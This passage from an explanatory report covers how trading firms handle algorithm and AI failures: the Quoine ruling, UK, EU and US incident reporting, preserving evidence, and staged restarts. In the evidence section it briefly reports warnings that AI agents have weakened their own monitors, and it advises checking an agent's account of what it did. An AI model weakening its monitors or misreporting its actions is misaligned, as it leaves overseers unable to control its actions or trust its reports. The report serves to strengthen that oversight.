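One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He pointed out that any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 itself emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning. In his view, a court should be able to undo such trades if nobody else has relied on them. His approach is fairer in this case, but traders would have to wait for a judge to decide whether an extreme price was a mistake. Under the majority's approach, the contract decides whether trades stand, so a platform that wants the power to cancel them must reserve it clearly in its terms.

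The majority's test would be harder to apply to AI, because someone who trains a model, unlike a programmer who chooses a fallback price, may not know what price the software will quote in an empty market. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's law on mistakes should treat such systems, a question that the court in *Quoine* did not have to answer.

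### Reporting the incident

UK firms must already tell the FCA anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to know. From 18 March 2027, the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) will also require them to report an operational incident if they reasonably believe it poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, to the soundness of the firm or others in the market, or to the market's stability or integrity. Under the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), they should report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets one of these tests.

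The new rules define an incident as something that disrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects that person's data. A runaway algorithm that trades only the firm's own money might do neither, even if it loses £300 million. The firm would still have to tell the FCA under the general duty.

The reporting requirements for near misses are less clear. Under the March rules, firms do not have to report them on the new form, although the general duty may cover a serious one. But in a speech for the FCA on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses (The Paypers, 2026). She also called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority, according to Legal 500.

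A speech does not amend the rules, and the guidance the FCA published with it creates no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026)). Until the FCA explains how the two fit together, a cautious firm would report serious AI near misses to its supervisor under the general duty. The FCA would probably expect to hear about a hard block that stopped an AI agent from sending an unintended £400 million order, but a blocked £40,000 order can stay in the firm's incident log.

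In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Firms must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month after that. Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026) notes that DORA and EU market-abuse rules can apply alongside the new UK regime, so one halt may require several reports.

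The US has no single equivalent. Banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred, but the rules that require exchanges to report system failures do not cover ordinary brokers. In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks and other critical industries to report AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, which cites Reuters.

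### Keeping the evidence and finding the cause

Before anyone repairs the system, staff should copy its logs, settings, software version and incoming market data. For an AI model, they should also save its instructions and anything else needed to reproduce its output. They should include records that an AI agent cannot alter, from trading venues and other systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, warns that agents have weakened their own monitors and recommends checking an agent's account of what it did.

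In October 2026, three US agencies issued guidance, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It tells them to find the root cause of an incident as well as fix the immediate weakness, to test in advance how they will return to normal operation, and to record their decisions and the remaining risks (*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026)). All of this applies equally well to trading systems.

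To confirm a cause, developers can feed the saved data into a copy of the faulty system and see whether it fails again. They then run the repaired version on the same data. If the unrepaired copy does not fail, the repaired version's success proves little, because the test may not have recreated the fault.

### Restarting in stages

A named person in the risk function should approve the restart, and the algorithm's owner should also have to agree. The approver needs a short written statement of the cause, the tests of the repair, the new limits and what could still go wrong. If the cause is unknown, the statement should explain how the firm has contained the fault, for example by removing the new module that was running when the fault appeared.

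The algorithm can then return in stages. The figures below are an invented example for an algorithm that trades every day.

| Stage | Order size and hard limits | Minimum time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of normal | One full day, including the opening and close | Orders match those of a test copy |
| 2 | 10% of normal | Two days | The firm's positions also match the venues' records |
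| 3 | 50% of normal | One week | The risk function has explained every alert |
| 4 | Normal | | The approver signs again |

Any unexplained alert would stop the algorithm again. The later stages matter because some faults appear only when orders are large enough. The hypothetical bond-dealing agents described earlier, for example, might behave perfectly while their orders were too small to move the price. The FCA's October guidance similarly suggests that firms run low-risk pilots before fully deploying new AI tools, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

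The board, or two directors it has authorized to act quickly, should have to agree to a restart if any of these is true:

- nobody has found the cause;
- the loss exceeded the maximum that the board had accepted;
- the same fault has returned after a repair;
- the restart requires looser limits than before.

The directors must decide how much the firm is prepared to lose if the repair fails. Sometimes the regulator decides before they do whether trading can resume. The CSRC stopped Everbright's proprietary trading, so the firm could not have resumed it even with a perfect repair.

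### When nobody finds the cause

When the cause of a fault is unknown, a successful trial is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Suppose it appears at random on one trading day in 20. Even if nobody has fixed anything, the algorithm has a 77% chance of running for a five-day week without trouble (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The chance of a clean run falls below 5% only after 59 trading days. A fault with a rare trigger, such as a shortened trading day before a holiday, may not appear during months of normal trading.

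The firm could retire the algorithm, go back to an older version with a long clean record, or restart with limits tight enough that it could afford another failure. Suppose the algorithm earns $50,000 a day, and the fault has a one-in-20 chance of recurring each day and would cost $10 million under the normal limits. The expected loss is then $500,000 a day, ten times the income. If tighter limits reduce the cost of a failure to $500,000 but halve the income, the expected loss and the income are both $25,000 a day, so the firm still has no reason to restart. To justify restarting, it would need even tighter limits or evidence that the fault is rarer.

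The limits must also run on a separate system. Everbright's spending control failed along with the software it was supposed to restrain, and a firm that does not know the cause of a fault can't be sure the fault won't affect its controls.

The lost income will put pressure on the approver. After 20 days, the halt in this example has cost $1 million, and everyone on the desk knows the figure. That money is gone whatever the approver decides, so only the next day's income and risk should count. But the income is certain and visible, while the next failure may never happen. The firm can make the comparison fairer by showing the expected loss from a restart beside the lost income in every daily update. It should also keep the approver's bonus independent of the desk's profits. A tested fallback algorithm that earns even half the usual income would remove much of the urgency.

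The approver, like other risk staff, may also be too cautious and withhold approval for too long. The desk should be able to appeal to the board's risk committee after, say, ten trading days, with both sides giving their reasons in writing.
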